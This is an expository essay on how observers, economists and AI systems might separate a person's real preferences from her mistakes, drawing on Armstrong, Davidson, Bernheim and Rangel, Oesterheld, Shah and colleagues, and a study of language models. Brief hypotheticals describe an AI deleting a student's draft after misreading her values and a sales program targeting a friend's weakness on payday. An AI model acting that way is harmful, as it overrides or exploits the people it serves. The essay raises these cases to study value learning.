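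The surrogates' own preferences may be one source of error. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates believe they should follow their partner's wishes but cannot entirely put their own aside. We would expect this if they simulate their partner's decision. Their own preferences need not make them less accurate, though, because couples often want the same things. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, cite a 1987 experiment in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had given their own.

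Eyal and colleagues tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Of 336 people they surveyed, about two thirds expected it to improve accuracy. In the first 15 of their 25 experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, told real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone was lying. The researchers told half of the 1,103 participants in the main comparison to adopt the other person's perspective. This half reported trying harder to do that, but they were less accurate by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = −0.26, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.40 to −0.12). The drop was statistically significant in only a few of the individual experiments, so it is safer to conclude that the advice does not help.

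Later experiments with friends, couples and spouses found no consistent benefit from taking the other person's perspective either. Doing so made participants rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In the final experiment, talking to the other person did improve accuracy.

These studies use two kinds of correct answer. In the tests with smiles and lies, the researchers knew which smiles were real and which statements were true. For wants, the correct answer was whatever the person said. Researchers can therefore tell when a daughter has misjudged what her father would say about a ventilator, but not whether he is right about how he would feel on one, and nobody can ask him once he is unconscious. If the friend says that she wants to save, a sister who predicted this answer scores a point even if the friend said it to sound responsible. Conversation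 also unsurprisingly helps people predict someone's answers, since the easiest way to learn what someone will say is to ask.

None of this research scored judgements of how rationally people pursue what they want. A researcher could ask the friend whether she is bad at saving, but her answer would depend on how well she judges herself, which is part of what an outsider is trying to assess.

### A stance or a fact

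Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an instinctive stance* that even if everyone agreed about the friend, including the friend herself, they would not have discovered a fact about her. In his view, saying that an agent has certain preferences means taking a stance towards it, or interpreting it for some purpose. People instinctively take much the same stance towards one another, so the stance feels like part of the world.

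Armstrong borrows the idea of a stance from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In Dennett's *intentional stance*, an observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. This helps predict how the program AlphaZero will play Go, just as treating planets as lumps of matter helps predict their orbits. Armstrong's *preference stance* also allows the agent to be bad at getting what it wants, and its purpose is to find out which preferences to satisfy.

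On this view, people's agreement is like their agreement that the three stars of Orion's Belt form a row. The stars lie at different distances and would not appear in a row from everywhere in the galaxy, but everyone on Earth sees them from nearly the same place. Armstrong accepts the parallel conclusion about minds. He says a superintelligent AI could know all of social science, predict people perfectly, and conclude that they are fully rational without being wrong. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks it is enough for people to have subjective preferences, which they can define using their own empathy and self-reflection.

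The post replied to a commenter called Veedrac, who had accepted that simplicity gives no reason to prefer a formula over its negation but denied that the same is true of physical people. In the discussion that followed, Veedrac argued that anyone who thought he had no preference for a happy life over one of pure agony would be factually wrong. In Veedrac's view, liking and suffering are real states, and a reward function only puts numbers on them.

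He compared this to measuring temperature. Anders Celsius's original scale gave boiling water 0 degrees and freezing water 100. A machine that maximised the reading would freeze a room on that scale and heat it on the modern one. Both scales describe the same temperatures, and choosing between them changes only the numbers. In the same way, Veedrac claimed, the fact that many reward functions fit one person does not show that her preferences are subjective. An AI should satisfy her preferences, whichever numbers represent them.

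The comparison exposes a gap in the argument from the theorem to the stance. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour and simplicity do not determine a reward function. Something else still might, since a fact can exist without showing up in behaviour. But Veedrac needs an independent test for preferences, like the one physicists have for temperature, where heat flows from the hotter object to the colder one. He suggests that we already know which mental states are good and which are bad. Armstrong replies that this knowledge comes from human empathy, which a generic observer would lack. Veedrac then asks whether an observer who fully understood conscious experience would still find no preferences in us.

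If conscious experience is real, such an observer could presumably tell that a burn hurts and that the person would like it to stop. That would rule out the negated reading, on which she wants the burn and is bad at getting it. It would not settle the case of the friend who enjoys buying a coat but feels sick three weeks later when she sees her bank balance. An observer could measure both feelings exactly without learning which one expresses what she wants, or whether the purchase was a mistake. Veedrac therefore has a good argument that there are facts about what people like, but these facts are not enough to separate what people want from their mistakes.

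### Charity, humanity and real patterns

Philosophers of language met a similar circle in the 1970s. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language cannot tell what he believes without knowing what his words mean, and vice versa. Donald Davidson's answer was the *principle of charity*, which says to interpret the speaker as mostly believing truths and reasoning coherently. He thought that a creature nobody could interpret this way would have no beliefs or wants at all. If he was right, the fully anti-rational reading of the chocolate buyer describes nobody, because someone who defeated all her aims would not count as having them.

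But charity can be too generous. A man looks for his keys in yesterday's coat after his wife has moved them to a drawer. An interpreter determined to make his beliefs true would have to suppose he is looking for something else. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed the *principle of humanity* instead, under which an interpreter should prefer the reading on which the other person's beliefs and wants relate to each other and to the world much as the interpreter's own do. Anyone in the husband's position would have believed the keys were in the coat, so the interpreter attributes that mistake to him. The principle also lets an interpreter make sense of the woman who pays 12 for chocolates after writing down 80, since he can imagine being swayed by the number and being annoyed to find out.

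Armstrong's *Humans interpreting humans* makes a proposal close to Grandy's: give an AI the normative assumption that one human's model of another is informative about the other's preferences and rationality. The word "informative" fits awkwardly with Armstrong's view that preferences are a stance. A thermometer is informative about a room because the room has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it. If nothing makes one interpretation of a person correct except how people interpret her, her acquaintances' models can only be informative about what other people, or she herself, would say.

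Dennett took a middle position in "Real Patterns" (1991), arguing that beliefs and wants are as real as any pattern that lets someone describe or predict events more briefly than by listing them. Recording whether a woman bought coffee on each day of a year takes 365 bits. If "she wants coffee on workdays" is right for all but ten days, an observer can instead state that rule and list the exceptions. Each exception takes about log₂ 365, or 8.5 bits, so the whole description needs about 85 bits plus the length of the rule. On Dennett's view, the pattern is real even if an observer misses it.

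Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns, each with its own ten exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which observer was right. His account has more trouble with a reading that reverses what the person wants. "She wants to avoid coffee on workdays and always defeats herself" fits the same days, with the same exceptions, as "She wants coffee on workdays", and is barely longer. Dennett rules it out by treating her as rational from the start, so the verdict comes partly from the stance he takes toward her.

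These positions give the acquaintances' judgement different roles. For Veedrac, it is evidence about the friend's real likings, and it could be wrong even if everyone shared it. For Dennett, it is evidence of a pattern, which an observer can check by predicting what she does. For Davidson, the standard is the best possible interpretation of her, so an actual acquaintance can fall short of it. If a reading makes her resemble the interpreter, Grandy's principle allows that resemblance to be either a sign that the reading is correct or what makes it correct. Armstrong makes human judgement the standard because he thinks there is no observer-independent fact to use instead.

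Until the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because they believed that newborns barely felt pain. If shared judgement is the standard, the babies began to prefer less pain only when medical opinion changed, which is hard to accept. Armstrong could answer that the doctors' own empathy would have condemned the practice if they had known more about infants. But then the standard is what people would judge if they were better informed, and someone has to say which information and whose judgement count.

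The same question arises over the friend's wedding presents. One acquaintance calls her careless and the other calls her dutiful. If there is a fact about whether she made a mistake, at least one of them is wrong, and an AI managing her account has a reason to keep looking for evidence. If the acquaintances' judgement is the standard, more evidence about her may never settle the disagreement, and the programmer has to decide which acquaintance the AI should follow.

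## Writing the judgement down as explicit rules

One acquaintance calls the friend careless for spending her savings on wedding presents, and another calls her dutiful. A programmer could avoid choosing between them by writing a rule for deciding which of her choices express what she wants and which are mistakes. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several such rules. Some use only the person's choices as evidence, while others use what people think of her or what goes on inside her head. Each rule needs a normative assumption that behaviour alone cannot supply, so its author has to add one, sometimes without saying so.

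### Discarding choices that do not count

Economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, and they infer preferences from choices. This is a problem when choices depend on something that seems irrelevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug first and said at what price they would sell it back. Everyone went home with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

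The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, proposed a rule for such cases. They describe each choice by its options and its "ancillary conditions", features of the setting that may affect the choice but that the economist treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. Option x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives the example of a cafeteria customer who never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, so every other snack ranks above liquorice for her. If her choice between chocolate and a banana depends on where they are, neither ranks above the other.

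If someone valued the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller, the rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but would not rank it against $5. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, the ranking is never circular, and that any criterion that draws finer distinctions overrules some of the person's choices.

The rule never overrules a choice, so it cannot by itself identify a mistake. If the friend overspends every month, the rule ranks spending above saving, and if she saves in one month out of twelve, it ranks neither above the other. In their 2008 working paper, Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule leaves some options unranked and say that economists can refine it by deleting "suspect" choices, which are those made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to take in information, process it or carry out her decision. In Thoma's example, a vegetarian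 with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie because she doesn't know that it contains no meat. The economist ignores that choice.

With deletions, the method can return something close to "she wants to save but is bad at it". An economist could delete the purchases the friend made when exhausted, find that she saves in all the remaining cases, and conclude that the deleted purchases were mistakes. But this works only if she has sometimes saved, and the economist has to decide which conditions are suspect. The chocolate buyer takes the box after writing 80 and declines it after writing 10. If the economist deletes the first choice, he concludes that she is better off without the box, and if he deletes the second, that she is better off with it. The number she wrote influenced her estimate both times, so he might have to delete both choices, leaving nothing to rank the options by. The vegetarian's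 case is easier because anyone can check what is in a mince pie.

### Whether there is a rational agent underneath

Infante and colleagues object to the whole project of correcting people's choices in this way. They call it *preference purification*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. If a choice that depends on its setting is an error, there must be something the person would have chosen without the error. Economists therefore imagine a rational agent with consistent preferences inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that gives it poor information and fails to carry out its decisions. They offer psychological explanations for the errors but not for the agent. Daniel Kahneman had already pointed out that rational behaviour needs a psychological explanation as much as irrational behaviour does.

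A defender might identify the inner agent with "System 2", the slow, reflective part of the mind in some psychological theories. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1 and seems mainly to support it, so they see no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce consistent preferences by itself.

They then ask the reader to imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better for him, and he still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent. If he acts on that inclination, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning.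 His choices then depend on the display, as Joe's do, so removing all of Joe's errors does not uncover a hidden preference.

The argument allows that people sometimes make mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing has probably made one. Those tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no comparable way to rank cake and fruit.

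The objection is most damaging to methods that always return a complete set of preferences. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed one in 2001 for a doctor treating an unconscious patient who had earlier answered survey questions about risky treatments. If the answers conflict, the doctor fits them with a model of choice that includes two biases, loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and distortion of probabilities. The doctor then removes both biases from the model and treats what is left as the patient's wishes.

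Someone correcting the mug prices this way would attribute the sellers' higher price to loss aversion and keep the figure of $3.12. Someone else could just as well say that people undervalue things they don't yet own, and keep $7.12. Infante and colleagues point out that the gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it which value is wrong.

Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's rule survives the objection because it does not require Joe to have a hidden preference. If he sometimes takes cake and sometimes fruit, and none of those choices is suspect, the economist accepts that neither is determinately better for him. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, says that the method should not presuppose "true preferences". He thinks that people probably combine the many sides of their experience into one evaluation only when they have to choose or answer a question. *The Econ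 within or the Econ above* defends purification differently. It distinguishes how well someone reasons from how well her attitudes fit together, and argues that an economist can correct her preferences by the second standard without supposing that there is a perfect reasoner inside her.

Thoma's reply works, but it makes the rule much more cautious than people are. After hearing a few complaints about her bank balance, the friend's acquaintances say that she wants to save. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would support that conclusion only if she chose to save in every case that remained after deletion.

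### Using other people's opinions

In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong assumes that one human's model of another is informative. An AI that accepted this assumption could use the acquaintances' opinions of the friend as evidence about her planner and reward function. It would reach a verdict in many cases where Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives none. It would also reject the negated reading, because nobody thinks of her that way.

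The assumption gives no measure of how informative an opinion is. Suppose each acquaintance's verdicts are right four times out of five, and the AI starts with even odds on whether the friend wants to save. If one acquaintance says she does, the odds rise to 4 to 1. If three say so, the odds rise to 64 to 1, provided they make their mistakes independently. Armstrong expects people to agree because they judge one another with the same mental machinery. If so, they also share its mistakes, and the second and third opinions add little. Nobody can measure how often the acquaintances are right without another way to find out what the friend wants.

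Armstrong points out that researchers already rely on this assumption without stating it. They choose scenarios and adjust their models until the agent behaves like a recognisable human, for example by treating it as almost rational when it has few options but not when it has many. He sees nothing wrong with this as long as they admit they are applying their own idea of human rationality. Researchers can test an image-recognition program on photographs whose contents are known, but they have no such test for a model of what people want.

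### Looking at what the person took into account

If opinions are hard to calibrate, a rule could instead depend on the person's internal processes. *Anchoring vs Taste* builds such a rule for the agent who pays £1 or £3 for chocolate after seeing a film about either a spinning wheel or a bar with nuts. The agent has two parts, a *modeller* that works out what is relevant and an *assessor* that puts a price on it. Both receive everything the agent sees.

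When the film is about nuts, the modeller asks the assessor what a chocolate bar is worth with or without nuts. When the film is about the wheel, the modeller asks only what a chocolate bar is worth, although the assessor has also seen the wheel and its number changes the price. The normative assumption is that anything important the modeller leaves out of its question is irrelevant to what the agent wants. The effect of the wheel is therefore a bias, and the effect of the nuts is probably a taste.

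A second agent could pay the same prices but have a modeller that includes the wheel and leaves out the nuts. Under the rule, this agent values the number on the wheel and has an irrational bias about nuts. Armstrong accepts this result, but adds that he wouldn't call such an agent human. The rule can distinguish the two agents, though they behave identically, because it uses information that their behaviour does not contain. This is how it avoids the theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour.

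The rule gives worse answers for wants that people don't notice. Suppose a man is happier in rooms with plenty of daylight but has never realised it. He compares two flats by rent and distance, but the light makes him favour the brighter one. Under the rule, this is a bias, although he would probably thank anyone who pointed the light out to him. The rule also handles borderline cases badly. *Three anchorings* describes three situations in which one detail changes the price of chocolate. One is clearly a bias, one is clearly a preference and one is debatable. The rule cannot classify any case as debatable, because it depends only on whether the modeller mentioned the detail.

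### Alice's poker hand

An observer who looked inside a human brain would have to work out what each part was doing, because nobody has found parts labelled "modeller" and "assessor". Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has four tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and let him win.

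Going by the cards, she would think that she is almost certainly ahead. Going by Bob's confidence, she might think that he has the winning pair. She may want the money, or she may want to lose, because she is attracted to Bob and thinks that winning will put him in a good mood. Her action depends on both:

| | Expects to have the better hand | Expects Bob to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Calls | Folds |
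| Wants to lose to Bob | Folds | Calls |

If Alice calls, either she wants the money and expects to win it, or she wants to lose and expects to. Asking her may not help, since people often lie about both poker and attraction. *Figuring out what Alice wants* acknowledges that her behaviour elsewhere, including how she responds when Bob flirts and what she tells her closest friends, would normally settle the matter, but only for observers who assume that she resembles other people. An agent that wanted Bob could in principle behave in every situation exactly as a money-loving Alice would.

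Armstrong then writes Alice's decision as a short program. It calculates

chance of winning = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

where h₁ depends on the cards, h₂ depends on how Bob behaves, and a is the weight she gives to the cards. She calls if the result is above 0.5. Suppose h₁ is 0.99 and h₂ is 0.2. With a = 1 the result is 0.99, and she calls because she expects to win. Now change the rule so that she calls when the result is *below* 0.5, and set a to 0. The result is 0.2 and she calls again, but this time she seems to be trying to lose.

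This reading depends on the name "chance of winning", and the programmer could have named the variable anything. If it were called "chance of losing", the same two programs would seem to have the opposite aims. The meaning of h₁ is fairly clear because it rises whenever Alice's cards improve. But an observer can see only that h₂ changes with how confident Bob looks. If Alice considers him a bluffer, the value that seemed to mean "Bob has a strong hand" could mean that he has a weak one.

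Armstrong answers by looking at how the variable is connected to everything else. If h₂ moves in the right direction each time Bob shows his cards, or rises when Alice's own cards improve, it probably estimates her chances. His harder example comes from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick out another word. Bob says "aquatic" to get Alice to choose "dolphin", but she chooses "New York". Each mistake makes her map of Bob's associations even less accurate. If the map belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, it makes more sense to say that she is trying to understand him and failing than to call the map a deliberate reversal of his thinking.

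This works better for beliefs than for wants. Bob's cards exist outside Alice's head, so an observer can check whether a variable tracks them. He has no similar check for the step that turns her estimate into an action. Even if "chance of winning" is the right name for her estimate and she calls whenever it is high, she might want to lose and have a faulty final step. The observer still has to assume that this step serves her wants, as he would if he had seen only her behaviour.

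### A formula for any object

Caspar Oesterheld's formula does not need labelled parts, because it treats the whole object as evidence. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to state precisely the ethical view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. He worked with cellular automata, simple simulated worlds made of cells that change state according to a fixed rule. Such a world has no built-in people or wants, so the formula has to find them. For an object *str* (a pattern of cells at a particular time) and a utility function *u* (a number for each possible history of the world), Bayes' rule gives

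P(u | str) = P(str | u) × P(u) / P(str)

Oesterheld thinks that "true intentions" do not exist in a purely physical world. He therefore interprets P(str | u) as the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have selected this object.

Suppose any of a hundred objects could occupy a certain place, and one is much better than the rest at keeping the room at 20 degrees. A chooser with that goal picks it half the time. A chooser who wants to increase disorder picks it a hundredth of the time, because disorder increases equally whichever object is there. If the two goals were equally plausible beforehand, finding that object there makes the temperature goal fifty times as probable as the disorder goal.

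Oesterheld suggests a prior for P(u) that favours goals with short descriptions. In the standard form of this prior, each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability. If the temperature goal takes three more bits to describe, its advantage falls from a factor of fifty to about six.

The object's welfare is then an average over all possible goals, weighted by their probabilities:

welfare = Σ P(u | str) × u(history)

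Adding this up for every object that ever exists gives the total to maximise. Meaningless patterns should hardly affect the total, since the formula is supposed to assign them mostly goals that rank all histories equally.

Assuming an approximately rational chooser rules out the negated reading, because someone who wanted a cold room would not pick a good heater. But the same assumption prevents the formula from recognizing a bias. A chooser who wanted money saved would be unlikely to pick a woman who overspends every month, so the formula counts her overspending as evidence that she wants something else. It might also count what evolution selected her body to do as something she wants. A healthy body is well suited to having children, so the formula would presumably give that goal some weight even if she wanted no children.

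The prior on simple goals does not exclude goals made to fit the object. Suppose a sensible goal takes 30 bits to describe, which gives it a prior of 2⁻³⁰, and a chooser with that goal would select this object about once in a thousand times, or 2⁻¹⁰. The product is 2⁻⁴⁰. The goal "this exact object should exist" can be described by stating the sensible goal and then using about 10 more bits to pick out the object from the others a chooser might select, for a total of about 40 bits plus a small fixed amount. A chooser with this goal would select the object almost every time, so the product is again close to 2⁻⁴⁰. This resembles the fully rational reading of the chocolate buyer, which Armstrong and Mindermann found to be about as simple as any other.

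Oesterheld also notes that no computer can calculate the formula exactly, and that applying it to the real world would require complete information about every particle. He adds that it needs an agreed theory of rational choice, and that trivial objects with trivial preferences might dominate the total. He presents the formula as a first step that later work may revise or discard.

One way to account for mistakes is to model the limits that cause them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. An observer can then expect mistakes where the best answer takes a lot of effort to work out. He does not need to list every bias, and such a list would probably omit some important ones. Resource rationality would not easily explain a person who always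 found the best option and then rejected it, because rejecting it would save her no effort. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the related possibility that many biases were good uses of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. They think this approach would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, and they object that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

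### Building a utility function from passing thoughts

In June 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda on how to combine a person's preferences into a utility function. It draws on his earlier idea that judgements about what people want and how rational they are consist mostly of brief thoughts. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* calls these thoughts *model fragments* and gives examples such as "he's being silly" and "I'm irrational around them".

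That post lists three ways for an AI to find such fragments. The AI could examine the brain directly. It could look for regret and surprise, which show that events differed from what the person expected. Or it could trust what people say in certain circumstances, such as when someone sober and relaxed confides in an impersonal computer. A worker who fears for her job is less likely to tell the truth in front of the whole office. Someone has to decide which circumstances to trust, and Armstrong expects people to do this partly by introspection.

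Armstrong explained the rest of the plan in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*. When a person imagines a situation, real or hypothetical, and labels something in it as better or worse, the mental picture and its label form a *proto-preference*. The AI collects these and combines them while respecting the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences. Armstrong was reluctant to discard any proto-preference and preferred to keep overruled ones with a very low weight.

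Suppose the friend thinks "I'd love that coat" in the shop and "I shouldn't have spent that" at home. The AI scores the first thought as +3 for buying the coat and the second as −2. With equal weights the total is +1, so the AI concludes that she wants the coat. But she also wishes that her feelings in shops influenced her less. If this meta-preference halves the weight of the first thought, the total becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the AI concludes that buying the coat is a mistake. Any weight below two thirds gives the same verdict. Her wish does not specify a number, so the programmer has to choose one or look for another preference about how much her wish should count. Armstrong accepted that any way of resolving such conflicts would be contentious, but thought that someone should write one out so that others could criticise it.

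A critic in the same discussion argued that proto-preferences are as hard to identify as preferences, because the AI needs to know which models and labels in a brain belong to the person. When Alice thinks about Bob, her brain contains a small model of Bob that includes his likes and dislikes, and the AI must not mistake those for hers. The critic also predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not find such models in a brain now or within ten years. Armstrong replied that better-and-worse judgements in people's mental models were identifiable in principle, but conceded that using neuroscience to find them was closer to science fiction for the moment. Even so, the critic was more optimistic about this approach than about any other way for an AI to learn values.

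The agenda was labelled version 0.9. Armstrong followed it with a much shorter summary and a toy model, and related posts appeared until at least October 2021. The title of one of the last, from August 2021, was still a question about what biases are, and another post proposed drawing preferences from psychology papers. Three years later, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote that distinguishing biases from preferences was still an unsolved conceptual difficulty, and cited Armstrong and Mindermann's result to show why.

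### Whether the answer should be a reward function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question what such a procedure should produce. A reward function gives every option a number, so any two options must be either ranked or exactly equal. People often can't compare their options this way. The friend may be unable to say whether a present for her cousin matters more than a week's reserve in the bank. If the two were exactly equal, adding a pound to the reserve would make it the better option, but she may still be unable to choose. A reward function that depends only on the current situation also cannot express a want that extends over time, such as seeing her mother at least once a month, because the value of a visit today depends on whether she has already been.

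Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as "generous" and "careless". A number for the wedding present omits the reason why the friend bought it, and that reason is what her two acquaintances disagree about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that reward functions are suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For broader tasks they suggest several other formats, which could record judgements about the friend like this:

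| Judgement | Format |
|---|---|
| Rent matters more than clothes, but presents and savings have no ranking | A partial order, which can leave pairs unranked |
| A coat is worth between 0.1 and 0.4 to her | A utility given as a range |
| She prefers a coat to more savings if the rent is paid, and savings if it is not | A conditional preference network |
| She wants to see her mother at least once a month | A formula in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events |
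| Missing the rent would be careless, but buying the present was not | A learned evaluative concept |

A formal judgement would combine entries like these with a description of when the friend fails to act on them, for example that she overspends when she is tired. An AI could then act for her when the entries give an answer and otherwise ask her.

These formats still require normative assumptions. A programmer can reverse every entry in a partial order and also reverse the account of how the friend acts on it, and the new pair will fit her behaviour as well as the old one. Most of the formats can also express anything that a reward function can, so they allow more readings of the same behaviour. However, they also let the programmer leave the present and the savings unranked. A reward function would have to assign a number to each, and an AI that maximised it would act on whichever was higher,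 even if the friend had never decided between them.

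## Training a model to make the judgement

A programmer who cannot write down a rule for separating the friend's wants from her mistakes can train a system on examples instead and leave it to find the pattern. Depending on the examples, the system might learn to do any of these things:

- predict her behaviour, for example that she will be broke by the twenty-fifth
- predict what people would say about her, for example that she wants to save but is bad at it
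- act on that verdict, for example by moving £200 into savings on payday

A system can do one of these well and fail at the next. The friend's bank statements contain enough information to forecast her balance, but no judgements of her. A system that has also learned what her sister would say about her might not use that knowledge to help her. A clothes shop's sales program could learn from the sister's remarks that the friend finds it hard to resist buying a coat on payday, and send her an advertisement that morning.

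### Learning wants and weaknesses together

The computer scientist Rohin Shah republished Armstrong's forum post on assigning humans any values. In his introduction, he asked whether machine learning could learn a person's biases and reward function at the same time, and he concluded from the post that this needs more assumptions. The scoring rule one reader sketched in the comments contains a suitable assumption. A planner and a reward function earn points together for predicting what a person does, and the reward function earns extra points by itself if it gives high values to those actions. The extra points count against the negated reading, which gives most of those actions low values.

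Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. A system that assumed noisy rationality could not tell whether she had underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or had overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A system that assumed she gives too much weight to immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

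To let a system learn such biases from data, the researchers simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent planned perfectly. The others included a short-sighted agent that saw only nearby rewards and an overconfident one that underestimated the risk of slipping. Including noisy versions of each, there were twelve agents in total. The researchers knew each agent's goals because they had built the agents themselves.

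The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. If the researchers knew the rewards, they could adjust the network until it reproduced an agent's behaviour. If they already had a trained network, they could hold it fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

Because any reward function fits any behaviour, they first assumed that an agent plans the same way on all similar maps. This did not rule out the negated reading, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the system the true rewards on 7,000 maps, so that it could learn the planner there and use it to infer the rewards on another 1,000. In the other, they assumed that the agent was close to optimal. They trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

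The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward function. The last column shows how often each method predicted the perfect agent's next move after the walls had changed.

| Method | Reward, all twelve agents | Reward, perfect agent | Moves predicted, perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67% | 87% | 61% |
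| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Both learned together, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Both learned together, no such start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning program, no network | 72% | 98% | 26% |

The system that started without assuming near-optimal planning predicted the agent's moves best but learned almost nothing about the agent's rewards. Errors in its planner and its inferred rewards had presumably offset each other, so the two together fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were useless by themselves. The exact program learned the rewards well but predicted the moves poorly. The last column probably understates how well it predicted them, because several moves were often equally good and a method got credit only for predicting the one the agent made.

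Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. Among the networks, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But a network only approximates planning, and the researchers thought the loss from this outweighed the gain from learning, as the perfect agent's 98 per cent suggests. Across all twelve agents, however, the exact program did worse than either successful learning method, mostly because of noise. It recovered at least 96 per cent of the reward from four of the five agents that had a bias but no noise, even though it made no allowance for the bias.

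Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming perfect planning can work so well here because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, however foolish its route. The friend who overspends never reaches the savings she wants, so her behaviour gives no such clue. The short-sighted agent is more like her, because it may never notice the best square. When that agent moved without noise, no method recovered more than 88 per cent of its reward.

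The assumption that someone plans the same way everywhere is also doubtful for people, as the researchers acknowledge. The friend might manage her employer's budget well. To learn the friend's planner from tasks with known rewards, a programmer would first need someone to say what she wanted in those tasks.

### The programmers' judgement in the labels

Armstrong shows how such judgements enter an ordinary machine-learning project. Suppose some programmers want to detect clickbait, meaning articles that people are likely to click on but would not really want to read. They collect examples, train a neural network on them and adjust its settings until the results look right. A website can count clicks, but someone has to judge what readers really want. The programmers make that judgement when they choose the examples, and again when they decide that the results look right. They may think of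 the second step as debugging, but it also puts their own opinions into the system.

Armstrong has no objection to this, but he advises programmers to check whether they are working on a subject where people disagree.

A high test score can hide such disagreement. Suppose two editors label 1,000 headlines and disagree about 50 of them, all for celebrity quizzes. One thinks readers are wasting their time, and the other thinks they are having fun. A detector that learned the first editor's opinions perfectly would score 100 per cent on her labels and 95 per cent on her colleague's, but the programmers couldn't tell from either score which editor was right. They could ask readers an hour later whether they were glad they had clicked, but they would then be making the normative assumption that the later answer is a better guide to what a reader wants than the click.

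### Language models as judges of other people

Language models learn to predict text, and novels, advice columns and online arguments are full of remarks about what others want and where they go wrong. Nobody therefore has to label examples like the friend's spending specially. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. This training gives the model plenty of material for learning the judgement, but the text also contains the writers' misconceptions about one another.

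*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on two tasks in which the right answer was what people had actually done. In the first task, the models predicted which of two gambles a person would choose. The 9,831 problems came from an existing dataset, and at least 15 people had answered each one. For example, someone might have to choose between $5 for certain and a 60 per cent chance of $10. The gamble has the higher *expected value* (the average payout over many plays), at 0.6 × $10 = $6, but many people prefer the certain $5.

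In the second task, the models interpreted choices instead of predicting them. They considered the 47 choices between bundles of items that Jern and colleagues had used with human participants, and judged how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular item. In one version the items were sweets, and in the other they were electric shocks. This table gives the correlations when the models reasoned in writing before answering:

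| Model | Predictions and people's choices | Predictions and highest expected value | Interpretations and people's, sweets | Interpretations and people's, shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

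People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the highest expected value, so GPT-4o predicted that people would gamble much more rationally than they did. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen. Models that answered without reasoning first did not predict people's choices well either. GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers looked like a mixture of rational predictions and ones that ignored the probabilities.

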